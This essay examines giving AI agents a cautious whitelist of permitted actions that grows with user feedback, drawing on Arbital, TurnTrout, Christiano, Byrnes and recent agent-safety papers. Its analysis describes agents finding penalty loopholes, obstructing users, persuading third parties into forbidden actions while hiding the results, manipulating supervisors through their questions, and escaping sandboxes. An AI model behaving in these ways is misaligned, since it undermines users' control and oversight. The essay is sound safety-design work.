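# Starting an AI agent on a short list of permitted options and widening it with user feedback

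## The proposal and the problem it answers

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as sending messages, editing files, booking tickets and operating other software. To do this well, it needs to know what the user wants, but at first it may have only a few instructions and its developers' assumptions about people in general. One proposal for this early period is to let the agent act freely only within a short, cautiously chosen list of permitted options, and to lengthen the list as the user gives feedback.

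An *option* here is anything the agent could do at a given moment, such as a keystroke, a tool call or a whole plan, depending on the level of detail the system uses. The agent's *option space* is the set of all its options at that moment, permitted or not. The *whitelist*, or allowlist, is the set of options the agent may take without asking; the agent refuses all others or refers them to the user. A *blacklist* is a set of forbidden options, and the agent may take any other. An option is *new* if the user has not judged it because the tool, setting or situation is new.

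Suppose an assistant reads a user's calendar and drafts email. The user corrects its drafts for a while, and they become good. On day 20 the user connects the assistant to a payment tool. The assistant can now pay an invoice from a firm the user already deals with, pay someone the user has never paid, or cancel a subscription, but the user has said nothing about any of these actions.

### Why new options are the dangerous ones

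By day 20 the assistant has learned a criterion that fits email, perhaps something like "deal promptly with whatever the inbox asks for". While the assistant could only write drafts, this criterion led to prompt, polite ones, and the user read each one before it went out. Once the payment tool is attached, the same criterion favours paying a stranger's invoice as soon as it arrives. The earlier corrections don't discourage this, because none of them was about money.

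Arbital's *Context disaster* calls this pattern "more options, more problems". (Arbital was an online encyclopedia where Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) The article's example is an AI that aims to make people smile. A weak system can only get smiles by doing its work well, but a more capable one could also give people heroin or stretch their mouths with steel fingers.

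The page puts the point semi-formally, and a simplified version is enough here. Let $V$ measure what people really value, with zero as the value of never running the agent, and let $U$ be the criterion the agent optimises. Write $\Pi_1$ for a narrow option space and $\Pi_2$ for a wider one, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the options with the highest expected $U$ in each. The bad case is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1] > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_2] < 0.$$

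Only the set of available options has changed. Arbital's fuller version tracks the agent's expectations separately from its programmers', so it also covers an agent that hides its aims. The simple case does not require deceit, because at the start both the agent and its programmers expect a good result.

The agent also gets no warning from $U$. If $\Pi_2$ contains everything in $\Pi_1$, widening the menu from $\Pi_1$ to $\Pi_2$ cannot lower the highest attainable $U$, so it never looks like a loss by the agent's criterion. Suppose $U$ is $V$ plus an error. A search for the highest $U$ favours options with high $V$, but it also favours options with a large positive error, an effect that the page discusses as Goodhart's Curse. The user's corrections have had a chance to shrink the error on familiar options, but on new ones, whatever error the learning left is still there. Most new options may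 be harmless, but the agent picks the one with the highest $U$, and badly overrated options score very well.

This somewhat overstates the ignorance of an assistant built on a modern language model, which will have learned general facts about money, including that invoices from strangers deserve suspicion. But that knowledge doesn't include whether this user pays bills immediately or on the last day, or which half-forgotten subscription the user would hate to lose.

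### The procedure

The proposal deals with new options in five steps.

1. **Begin with a whitelist.** The developer, the user or both choose the options that the agent may take without asking. For the assistant these are reading the calendar and drafting email.
2. **Notice an option outside it.** Before acting, the agent checks whether the option it is about to take is on the list.
3. **Refuse or ask.** An agent that refuses falls back on a *baseline policy*, a way of behaving that people already trust, such as doing nothing or copying a human. (In the formal models this human is a *mentor*, someone trusted who can act in the agent's place or tell it what to do.) An agent that asks puts a *query* to the user and waits.
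4. **Record the answer.** The user may give an *approval*, which covers the one proposed action, or a *standing permission*, which covers all future actions of a stated kind and puts that kind on the whitelist straight away.
5. **Widen the list when the expansion rule is met.** The *expansion rule* is the test that decides when feedback suffices to move an option onto the whitelist.

Suppose the electricity bill arrives on day 20. Paying it is not on the assistant's whitelist, so the assistant asks, and the user says yes. The assistant pays that bill, but the whitelist doesn't change. If the user keeps approving electricity bills, the expansion rule will eventually add them to the whitelist, and the assistant will stop asking about them. Paying a new payee and cancelling a subscription will remain off the whitelist.

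Step 4 has to record what the user agreed to, but the yes could have been about this company, about household bills or about payments in general. Permission can also go out of date. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) lists possible changes in a user's preferences among the open problems, for instance when the user stops trusting an entity. Long-standing advice in computer security is to be sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier permission check, and a standing permission is such a result. A workable version of the procedure therefore also needs a way to remove options from the list.

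### Whitelist against blacklist

An agent with a blacklist $B$ can choose any option in the option space outside $B$, so whoever writes the list has to think of each bad option before the agent does. An agent with a whitelist $W$ can choose only from $W$. When the user connects a payment tool, the option space grows but $W$ stays the same. The agent with the blacklist can now choose every option the tool adds, except those that somebody foresaw and put in $B$.

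Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* that they will lose this race. If an agent's criterion ranks some plan highest and its programmers penalise that plan, the next-best plan is likely to be a similar one that just avoids the penalty. In his story, programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage, but as its abilities grow, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers penalise heroin, and the AI switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited schedule, and the AI sets out to invent one that is not on it. After later patches, it moves on to a machine that will administer the heroin, then to paying humans to do it, then to an advertising campaign.

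The page states three preconditions for the argument. First, the agent must be searching for whatever satisfies its criterion, so that it keeps searching when one answer is blocked. Second, the domain must be rich. In tic-tac-toe, one can check every square and be sure that none is a disguised equivalent of the centre, but nobody can list all the substitutes for heroin. Third, the agent must lack an exact specification of what is valuable, because with one it would reject the bad substitutes unaided. Yudkowsky adds that people sometimes behave like this too. When a law bans a profitable practice, they very often switch to a similar one that barely satisfies the letter of the law.

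Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied underneath that he did not dispute the reasoning. He thought a design of the form "maximise this, except in these bad ways" was "totally doomed" for many reasons, and he expected reasonable developers to explore something else. Yudkowsky said they disagreed about whether advanced agents will maximise over a rich space of options. He expected that they would, even if they were designed to do only what people approve of, and he said he would mark this premise on the page.

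The case for a whitelist doesn't depend on assuming an optimiser, because computer security reached the same conclusion without one. E. Glaser suggested in 1965 that systems should base access on permission rather than exclusion, and by the mid-1970s this was one of the field's design principles, called *fail-safe defaults*. A system denies access by default and grants it only under conditions the protection scheme identifies. This is safer because the designers of any large system will have considered some objects inadequately, and those objects stay closed. Mistakes are also easier to catch, since a faulty rule for granting permission tends to refuse access, which people notice quickly, while a faulty rule for excluding tends to allow it, which can go unnoticed throughout normal use.

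This applies almost unchanged to the assistant. If the whitelist accidentally omits known invoices, the assistant asks the user an unnecessary question the same day, whereas a user whose blacklist omits cancelling subscriptions finds out when the service stops working.

Both arguments concern what the lists omit. They apply much less to a whitelist entry that is too broad. "Pay invoices from known firms" lets through a forged invoice bearing a known firm's name. Even "draft email" permits a draft meant to persuade a colleague to pay the stranger's bill, and the only protection is that the user reads drafts. Yudkowsky, who wanted AI systems to work inside "conservative categories containing actively whitelisted strategies", saw this problem. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* warns that a conservative category may still include some dangerous instances, and that a sufficiently powerful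 search would look for them. So a whitelist makes the agent safer by default, but how much safer depends on how well somebody has described the entries.

### Between a fixed list and constant asking

The user connected the payment tool to have bills paid. A whitelist that never grows would be simpler, but it would permanently restrict the assistant to calendar and email, so it would never pay a bill. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an index of the encyclopedia's pages on the subject, lists this outcome as "Safe but useless". An incomplete whitelist causes missed opportunities but no unsafe behaviour, as Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued in *Worrying about the Vase* in 2018. That trade-off is reasonable for a week but not for ten years, and the fifth step is meant to end it.

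At the other extreme, the agent could ask before every action. That is safe as long as the user reads the questions, but the agent would ask the same question about the tenth electricity bill as about the first, because each approval covers only one action. Actual systems tend to ask selectively. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system in which the developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval and scrolling a page never does. Clicking a button is a "maybe", so a language model decides whether to ask the user about that click. This reduces the number of questions considerably. But the system relies on the developer's labels and the model's judgement of harm, and doesn't consider what the user has allowed before.

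Users can also write the rules themselves. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money and three other kinds of action. A single rule for spending applies equally to the known invoice and the new payee.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general account of how to build agents, describes the scheme closest to the five steps. The scheme sorts actions into three tiers. The agent performs low-risk, reversible actions and logs them, performs medium-risk ones and notifies the user, and stops for approval before anything high-risk, costly or irreversible. The user can set the thresholds, or the system can learn them. For example, if the user always approves web searches, the system approves them automatically from then on. This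 rule expands what the agent can do without asking, but it doesn't specify how many approvals count as "always".

Christiano would object that the list is the wrong thing to build. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes an advanced AI that takes on limited jobs and asks its user before it develops new technology or takes control of new resources. In a comment there, Christiano preferred to have the agent learn such restraint. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the agent would learn from the rejections to avoid them. He thought it was an empirical question which of these lessons would be hard to learn. Yudkowsky did not object to trying both, but he feared that with a very powerful system the evidence might come too late to be useful.

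For an assistant with a payment tool the stakes are lower, and Christiano's route looks quite promising in the long run, but it doesn't cover the first days. Until the user has rejected something, the system has nothing to learn from, and the first rejection may concern money that has already been spent. A whitelist covers this period, and the user's answers to its queries are the feedback a learning system needs. A distinction that Christiano (2016) drew in the same debate helps show why the query matters. He distinguished hoping that a system will extend a concept to new cases as people intended, which he had no confidence in, from having a process that one can actually run to decide whether a case falls under the concept. Asking the user is such a process, though it is only as reliable as the user's answer.

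### Where the parts come from

No single person originated the whole procedure. Refusal by default comes from computer security. Yudkowsky argued against blacklists. He also proposed that an agent stay close to approved cases and flag any other step for the user to check, an idea that Christiano's comment shows was being discussed by March 2016. TurnTrout applied whitelisting to changes in the world and let the agent propose additions to its list. In a 2023 white paper, OpenAI discussed limits on what commercial agents may do. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers, among other designs, agents that start with a default attitude to risk and adjust it partly to the user's. The idea of a mentor and the theorems about agents that defer to one come from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward.

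## What the list contains: actions, effects or concepts

How much protection a whitelist gives depends on what its entries describe. For the assistant with the payment tool, an *action* entry might permit calls to the tool that pay someone in the address book less than 100 euros. An *effect* entry might permit a change in the world, such as an unpaid bill becoming a paid one. A *concept* entry might permit "ordinary household bills", where the assistant has learned what counts as ordinary from bills the user approved. All three permit much the same payments in routine cases, but they give different results in unusual ones, and checking them requires very different mechanisms.

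### Actions and tool calls

Magentic-UI's labels for uploading, scrolling and clicking are entries of this kind, and so is a user's "Ask me first" for spending money.

Entries that name actions are easy to check. When a language model uses a tool, it outputs the tool's name and some arguments, such as a payee and an amount, and ordinary code can compare these with the list before anything runs. The check takes almost no compute, and no wording in an invoice can change its result.

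In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues say that an agent's limits can be set by the developer of the underlying model, the company that builds the agent on it, or the user. They would have the user authorise any decision too important to get wrong, such as a large irreversible payment, and would bar agents altogether from some actions, such as controlling weapons. They also note that developers cannot currently guarantee how a model will behave. A model may therefore break a limit that exists only in its training, whereas a limit in the code around it applies whatever the model outputs.

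Action entries work best when each consequential operation has its own name, such as "pay". An entry like "click" is nearly useless because a click can scroll a page or empty an account.

Lists of permitted actions don't account for consequences. An entry such as "Pay a known firm up to 100 euros" permits the assistant to pay a bill the user is disputing, pay the same bill twice, or pay the day before rent is due and leave too little in the account. The check can't distinguish these payments from harmless ones. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. A whitelist entry for "purchases" would have allowed the agent to buy the ticket.

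It helps to narrow an entry, for example to groceries under 50 euros or to one payment per bill. But a broad entry with a growing number of exceptions is a small blacklist inside the whitelist, and it still permits anything nobody thought to forbid.

### Permitted changes between kinds of object

The list could contain permitted changes, since the user minds a double payment because of the missing money. TurnTrout worked out a design of this kind in 2018. The agent divides what it observes into objects and assigns probabilities to the possible classes of each one. For example, it may think something is a chair with probability 0.5, a phone with 0.3 and a computer with 0.2. When the agent acts and these beliefs change, it adds up the probability that has moved from one class to another. There is no penalty if people have demonstrated that this kind of change is acceptable, for instance on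 video. Otherwise, the penalty is proportional to the probability moved.

Suppose the agent knocks something off a table, and its probability that the object is a vase falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while its probability for "shards" rises by 0.8. If "vase to shards" is not on the whitelist, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.8 times some weight. This penalty is subtracted from the agent's usual reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh it, whereas a permission check would block the action regardless of the reward.

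Each entry specifies the direction of a change, so the list can permit mending a vase without permitting breaking one. This is an advantage over cruder impact measures that add up how much the world has changed, because they penalise breaking a vase and saving one equally.

TurnTrout tested the design in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of at most five by five squares. The agents earned reward for reaching a goal quickly and lost none for breaking things on the way. An ordinary learning agent broke over 80 vases. The agent with a whitelist finished every level without breaking anything, as long as the simulated noise in its perception stayed moderate. Somebody had already decided what the objects were in these toy worlds, so the result shows that the mechanism works when that problem is solved.

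Listing every pair of classes soon becomes impractical, so he also proposed a version that works by similarity. The agent places each object on a learned map, called a *latent space*, where similar objects should lie close together. A change is then a move from a point $z_1$ to a point $z_2$, and the whitelist $W$ stores the start $s$ and the end $e$ of each demonstrated change. The dissimilarity of an observed change is its distance to the nearest entry:

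$$D(z_1, z_2) = \min_{(s,e)\in W}\big[\,d(z_1, s) + d(z_2, e)\,\big],$$

where $d$ is ordinary straight-line distance.

In a small example, the map has two coordinates. The first stands for the kind of payee, and the second is 0 for an unpaid bill and 1 for a paid one. The whitelist has a single entry, paying the electricity bill, which is a move from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The gas company is a similar payee, so paying its bill is a move from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and the dissimilarity is $1 + 1 = 2$. Paying a stranger's invoice is a move from $(6,0)$ to $(6,1)$, and the dissimilarity is $6 + 6 = 12$. The formula rates the stranger's invoice as less similar than the gas bill, as one would want. However, if the assistant takes back the electricity payment, a move from $(0,1)$ to $(0,0)$, the dissimilarity is also $1 + 1 = 2$, the same as for paying the gas bill.

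Reversing a whitelisted change can never score more than $2\,d(s,e)$, so the reversal scores low whenever the start and end are close together. One reader of the 2018 post raised the underlying worry. To let an agent paint any tile, the whitelist would need entries for red to blue, blue to red, red to yellow and so on, and the demonstrations will not contain them all, so the system has to generalise. But if it generalises from "red tile to blue tile" to the reverse, the reader asked, what stops an AI in charge of traffic lights from generalising from "red light to green light" to the reverse? Turner said he did not see how to get reasonable generalisation here, though he was unsure how serious the problem was.

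TurnTrout noted that his whitelist takes no account of information. An agent could pass a strong magnet over a hard drive without penalty, because the drive would still be a drive. A bank balance is also information, so before the design could cover payments, somebody would have to make bills, balances and subscriptions into objects that the agent tracks. The small map above assumes this has been done. The way the agent defines its objects would also have to stay the same. If it comes to see a floor as a collection of tiles, prising up the tiles no longer breaks anything on its list.

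### Clinginess

The most discussed objection is that the agent may interfere with other people. TurnTrout calls an agent *clingy* when it prevents changes that others make as well as its own. If "active subscription to cancelled subscription" is not on the assistant's list, the assistant incurs a penalty whether it or the user cancels a subscription, so it has a reason to get in the user's way. In the extreme case, he wrote, the easiest way to avoid penalties may be to put the relevant objects into some protected stasis. A critic considered this the most damning failure, because adding a safeguard to a well-behaved AI should at least not make it behave worse.

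The obvious fix is to penalise only changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. Turner doubted that this would be enough, because people react to what the agent does. If the assistant reports that money is tight and the user cancels a subscription in response, the report has caused a change that is not on the list. He concluded that restricting people's freedom to act is a side effect that his measure leaves out.

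Much of this trouble comes from turning the list into a penalty that the agent tries to minimise. The same list could instead serve as a filter on the agent's own proposals, allowing only those whose expected effects are on it. The agent would then have nothing to gain from stopping the user. But this check has to happen before the agent acts, so someone or something has to predict the effects.

### How well current models predict effects

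Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested similar gates, except that theirs compared forecasts with safety rules instead of a list of permitted effects. In both designs, a language model acting as a *world model* forecasts what a proposed action would lead to, and the system uses the forecast to decide whether to allow the action.

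Four language models acted as agents under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no forecasts. In the second, it could choose when to ask for a forecast and whether to follow it. In the third and strictest, a gate checked each eligible action, blocked it if the forecast was bad, and checked the agent's next attempt too. The tasks came from HarnessAudit, a set of digital workflows with limits on tools, resources and the flow of information, and from IS-Bench, a simulation of household chores.

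The table compares the first condition with the strictest. The two digital scores run from 0 to 100, and the household figure is the percentage of all runs confirmed as both successful and safe.

| Agent | Digital: safety | Digital: completion | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
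| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

On the digital tasks, which are closer to paying bills, the gate raised every agent's safety score. On the household tasks, it helped one agent a great deal and left the other three somewhat worse off. It also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per digital task and 3.2 times as many per household task. Merely offering forecasts did little. Two of the four agents became less safe on the digital tasks, and GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for a forecast on the household tasks.

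The forecasts were inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues gave seven models recorded runs and asked whether the current action, or an action up to five steps later, would break a rule, and which rule. Most steps in such runs are harmless, so a model can be right most of the time and still miss many of the risky ones. Several models caught a much smaller share of the risks when asked about a later step, although the decline was uneven. In the household tasks, the models were particularly poor at detecting risks when they had only general guidance or rules extracted from other examples. That is discouraging for a new agent, which lacks specific rules about its user.

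To test whether the gate worked because its forecasts were good, the researchers altered them, using Qwen3.5-27B as the agent. When they replaced the explanation of each forecast with irrelevant text but kept the verdict, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5. They then reversed the verdicts, so that the gate blocked steps forecast to be safe and allowed those forecast to be risky. The safety score was 90.1, compared with 85.1 for the unaltered forecasts, but task completion fell to 13.7. This is probably because an agent stopped at nearly every harmless step does very little and so breaks few rules, which makes a high safety score poor evidence that the forecasts were good.

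The payment tool's immediate effect is easy to predict because the balance simply falls by 60 euros. The effect that would justify the work of forecasting is the rent payment that fails two days later, but forecasts are least reliable for delayed effects like this.

### Conservative concepts

A concept entry permits cases of an approved kind, but any handful of examples fits many concepts. In an example on Arbital, someone says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and no to 4, 14 and 28. "Odd numbers" fits these answers, and so do "odd numbers from 3 to 19", "prime numbers from 3 to 19" and "only 3, 5, 13 and 19". An ordinary learning system tends to learn the simplest rule, "odd numbers", and will then accept −1 and $9^{999}$. Yudkowsky wanted a *conservative* concept, a rule that is still fairly simple but accepts as few cases as possible. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still, but it isn't simple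 and it never accepts a new case.

In his test case, an AI sees five burritos and five things that are not burritos, and it has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the counterexamples was poisoned, the simplest rule for telling the two groups apart doesn't need to exclude poison, and a burrito laced with botulinum toxin may pass. If a burrito with botulinum is added to the counterexamples, the AI may still allow ricin, and if ricin is added too, it may still allow radioactive iodine. The hope is that a narrow concept based on the good burritos will exclude all poisons, including those nobody thought of, because none of the good examples contained any.

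A reader asked whether this was just a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives, and another commenter wrote down what such a classifier would minimise. In tidier notation it is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,(100\,F_{+} + F_{-}) + \lambda R,$$

where $F_{+}$ is the rate of false positives, $F_{-}$ is the rate of false negatives, $R$ is a penalty for complicated rules and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Yudkowsky had already resisted the reader's summary. Every classifier is meant to avoid false positives, he replied, and the trouble is that the training examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. The formula bears him out if $F_{+}$ comes from the labelled examples. With no poisoned burrito among them, a rule that admits poison makes no errors at all, and it is simpler than a rule that excludes poison, so it wins however heavily one weights false positives. A conservative learner has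 to put a price on how much a rule admits among the cases that nobody has labelled.

For the payment tool, suppose the user has approved three electricity bills and a water bill, all for between 30 and 65 euros and all from firms the user has paid for years. "Any bill" fits these approvals. A conservative concept would be closer to "utility bills of the usual size from long-standing suppliers". It admits next month's electricity bill and excludes the stranger's invoice, a bill for 900 euros and a payment in a foreign currency, although the user has said nothing about any of these. (How far one approval ought to reach is a separate question.)

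Arbital adds that the concept should cover the causes of what the agent observes, because two burritos can look identical when only one is poisonous. Likewise, a forged electricity bill can look exactly like a real one, but the real one is acceptable because the user consumed the electricity. A concept based only on how bills look accepts both. To tell them apart, the assistant needs some evidence of the debt, such as a meter reading or a contract.

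### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2016) proposed instead that the AI start with a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, which need not be the most burrito-like thing. An AI unsure whether poison matters would leave it out, because an unpoisoned burrito counts as a burrito under more of the possible meanings.

Yudkowsky was not convinced that this comes to the same thing as conservatism. Suppose the good examples were fresh burritos and the bad ones were stale. An AI that maximises the probability of "burrito" might remove every trace of staleness and keep going past anything a person would call fresh. It might even find a weird object whose appearance fools people into being certain it is a burrito. He granted that an AI with enough imagination would also consider that a burrito can be too fresh, and that trying to satisfy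 many such hypotheses at once might amount to conservatism. He thought building conservatism in directly might be easier for systems that are not vastly superhuman.

Three days later Christiano (2016) went further and argued that caution could emerge from ordinary learning, without a theory of conservative concepts. Suppose that the AI is rewarded according to a working test for burritos. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, an AI that learns it can earn a high reward by making only definite burritos. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the AI could not tamper with and that would recognise poisons unknown to its builders. Christiano replied that the crux was how capable the judge has to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but thought it more likely that one only modestly more powerful than the AI would be enough. If about one burrito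 in a hundred went to the judge, each evaluation could use 50 times the resources that went into making the burrito. He was not certain, and said that the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy by which the judge wins.

The same arithmetic applies to payments. A user who checks one payment in a hundred has time to call the supplier about it, but the assistant sends the other ninety-nine based on what it has learned. In its first weeks, it has four approved bills to learn from, which are at least enough to define a narrow concept.

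### Permitted steps with a forbidden sum

Even if every entry on the list is sound, the agent can combine entries to reach a result nobody would have permitted. For example, a limit of 100 euros per payment still allows ten payments totalling 1,000 euros. TurnTrout's scheme treats this kind of chaining as legitimate, so permission to turn $a$ into $b$ and $b$ into $c$ is also permission to turn $a$ into $c$. That is sensible for vases but less so for money. A user may be happy for the assistant to move 100 euros from savings to the current account and to pay a 100-euro bill from there, but not to repeat both steps until the savings are gone. A limit on the monthly total would fix this particular case, but someone would have to think of adding it.

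Combinations of permitted actions are harder to control when they involve other people. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to send email but not to take a certain other action. Using only permitted steps, it emails someone who is not its user, convinces them to take the forbidden action, and hides the consequences from the user.

A list of effects can catch this only if the colleague's payment counts as an effect of the email. TurnTrout raised the same question about a forest fire. An agent might light the fire, persuade somebody to light it, incite somebody without meaning to, or set off a long chain of events that ends with somebody lighting it, and he could find no principled point at which responsibility stops. If the gate counts everything that people do in response to an email, the assistant can hardly write to anyone, since most email is meant to get people to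 do things. If it counts none of these responses, it doesn't limit persuasion at all. A conservative concept does a little better, since an email urging a colleague to pay a stranger is unlike the drafts the user has approved, but it works only if the assistant recognises that the email is urging this.

Checking each step more carefully does not solve the problem either. In one condition, Zhao and colleagues executed each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, so that the gate judged the actual outcome instead of a forecast. Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.7 for safety, no better than its 85.1 with forecasts, and rule violations still occurred later in the runs.

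The remedies in the white paper apply to the sequence of actions. The company running the agent can pause it at intervals until a human reviews and reauthorises it, and can restrict its contact with the outside world to monitored channels. Shavit and colleagues also suggest confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but warn that existing sandboxes may not contain highly capable agents. The user's habit of reading the assistant's drafts is a monitored channel, which is a good reason not to give "send email" and "pay" standing permission in the same week.

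### Cases that meet the criteria in letter only

A sound list can also fail because of how the agent comes up with its options. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, proposed a rule similar to a whitelist. An action is acceptable only if it matches each of several descriptions by less than 1%, including "I'm causing destruction", "the supervisor wouldn't like this" and "I'm changing my own motivation and control systems". If no action passes, the agent does nothing, which always counts as acceptable. People are responsible for keeping the agent away from jobs where inaction is dangerous, such as driving a car or running the electric grid.

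Byrnes noted that the agent might find every action problematic and never do anything, so it needs to be able to gather evidence that an action is acceptable, mainly by asking its supervisor. It might then phrase its questions to get the answer it wants. To prevent that, he would not let the agent's ordinary motivations choose the words. The agent could decide to press a button that sends the supervisor a dump of data, which the supervisor would inspect with tools for reading the agent's internal workings.

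Another commenter raised a different objection to the rule. If an optimisation process has access to handwritten criteria and searches for options that satisfy them, it will find options that satisfy the written criteria and violate the unwritten ones. The commenter argued that the criteria are useful only if the AI generates its ideas some other way. The underlying system could be an AI with no regard for people and some constraints added, or an AI whose ideas already come from learning about people.

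Suppose that one option in 10,000 is bad but passes the criteria by mistake. An agent that considers ten ordinary ways to handle a bill will come across such an option about once in a thousand bills. Under the same criteria, an agent that searches through a million possibilities will find about a hundred of them every time, and if one of these scores best on its goal, it will choose that one. For example, suppose the assistant's goal is to keep payment reminders out of the inbox, and the whitelist allows payments of the usual size to known firms. It could pay every supplier again each morning so that no account is ever in arrears. This would stop the reminders, and the whitelist would allow every payment.

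Byrnes has a partial answer. He expects an AI to learn what people would widely regard as uncontroversial by watching them, so his criteria need not be handwritten rules. He also wants several independent lines of evidence before the agent acts: it has seen the user do something similar, it has seen other people do it while the user looked on contentedly, and it has asked and been told yes. The daily payments would fail all of these tests. But learned concepts will also be wrong in some cases, and a wide enough search will find those cases, so the commenter's question about where the ideas come from remains unanswered. An assistant built on a language model starts out reasonably well, because most of what it proposes resembles things that people have written about doing. Its developers lose some of this advantage whenever they train it to search harder for proposals that pass the check.

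## How narrow the first list should be, and what that costs

When the user connects the payment tool, somebody has to decide which of its options the assistant may use straight away. The user has said nothing about money yet, so the first list is partly a guess. The assistant may take risks the user would never have agreed to if the list is too broad, but a list that is too narrow leaves bills unpaid that the user would happily have let it pay.

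### The case for caution

The argument for erring on the narrow side has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody yet knows this user's attitude to risk.
2. Acting boldly for a cautious user wrongs them more than acting cautiously for a bold one.
3. So the agent should begin cautiously.

The second premise comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak's *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), which is about how much risk people today may take on behalf of future people, whose preferences they don't know.

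Buchak understands an attitude to risk as the weight someone gives to the worse outcomes of a choice compared with the better ones. It is separate from how much they value each outcome and how likely they think it is. For a choice with one bad and one good outcome, the formula is

$$\text{value} = u_{\text{bad}} + r(p)\,(u_{\text{good}} - u_{\text{bad}}),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the good outcome and the function $r$ expresses the attitude. A risk-neutral person has $r(p) = p$, and a cautious one might have $r(p) = p^2$. In her example, success as a musician is worth 10 and has a probability of 0.1, success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.99, and failure at either is worth 0. The risk-neutral person narrowly prefers music, by 1 to 0.99. The cautious person prefers law, by 0.98 to 0.1. Buchak regards a wide range of such attitudes as reasonable and sees little hope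 of an argument that would make everyone converge on one.

Under her *Risk Principle*, when we choose for somebody else, we should go by that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She gives the example of driving a carpool and finding that the seatbelts in the back don't work. She would need everyone's permission to drive them with broken belts, but not to be late because she was fixing the belts, even if it turned out that they would all have preferred to ride without them.

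Buchak's principle supports starting with a narrow list, but once the agent has learned that its user is fairly willing to take risks, it should choose according to that attitude. Keeping the list narrow after that would violate the principle. Buchak leaves open whether moving away from caution requires knowledge, consent or only sufficient evidence.

She also thinks it is unreasonable for a rule to look only at the worst outcome, because that gives no weight to the chance of something good. Her very speculative limit on caution is to care about the worse half of outcomes roughly five times as much as the better half, which corresponds to about $r(p) = p^{2.5}$.

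We can use that function to check what the principle would allow the assistant to do. Suppose paying the electricity bill saves the user 3 euros' worth of trouble but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong and costing 100 euros. Having the assistant pay it is worth about 2.90 euros to a risk-neutral user and 2.74 to the most cautious reasonable user, so both would want the bill paid. But a 2% chance of losing 2,500 euros to a forged invoice is equivalent to a loss of 50 euros for the risk-neutral user and about 123 for the cautious one.

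Attitudes to risk also matter less when a gamble repeats. Buchak compares a coin flip that pays ten dollars or nothing with a certain four dollars. People may reasonably differ over a single flip, but over a long series almost everyone should choose the coin, because the average payout will be very close to five dollars. This suggests that not knowing the user's attitude to risk is a good reason to hold back on a rare large payment but a weak reason to hold back on monthly bills. However, this averaging relies on the flips being independent, and an agent's mistakes often aren't. If the assistant misunderstands which account to pay from, it may repeat the mistake with every bill, so the losses add up instead of averaging out.

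### Whether a missed gain counts for less

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán, questions the second premise. Suppose a financial planner is more cautious than the client. The client is less likely to lose the original investment, but also less likely to get the high returns that a riskier portfolio might have brought. Future income is the same kind of good as the money already in the account, so the client has lost something too and has grounds for complaint. The paper argues that treating exposure to a loss as much worse than the loss of a chance assumes a strong kind of risk aversion. The argument for treating an unknown user as cautious therefore already assumes a cautious person's view of risk.

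This seems right as a criticism of the premise, and the sums can be large. In a Charles Schwab table that Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce for a different purpose, a hypothetical conservative portfolio grows from $10,000 in 1970 to about $390,000 by 2014. An aggressive one reaches about $892,000, though its worst loss is 44%, compared with 14% for the conservative one. The annual returns are 8.1% and 10.0%, so one average year of caution would have cost only about $190 on the original $10,000. The objection is therefore a strong argument against staying cautious for decades but a much weaker one against starting cautiously.

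Buchak admits she doesn't know why there should be an asymmetry, since decision theory doesn't obviously suggest one. She relies on its fit with our considered practices when we decide for others or complain about their decisions. People's actual behavior supports her less than one might expect, because a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, cited in Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), found that people don't systematically choose more cautiously for others. This doesn't refute Buchak, who appeals to practices that survive reflection, but it does mean the carpool example doesn't show how everyone behaves.

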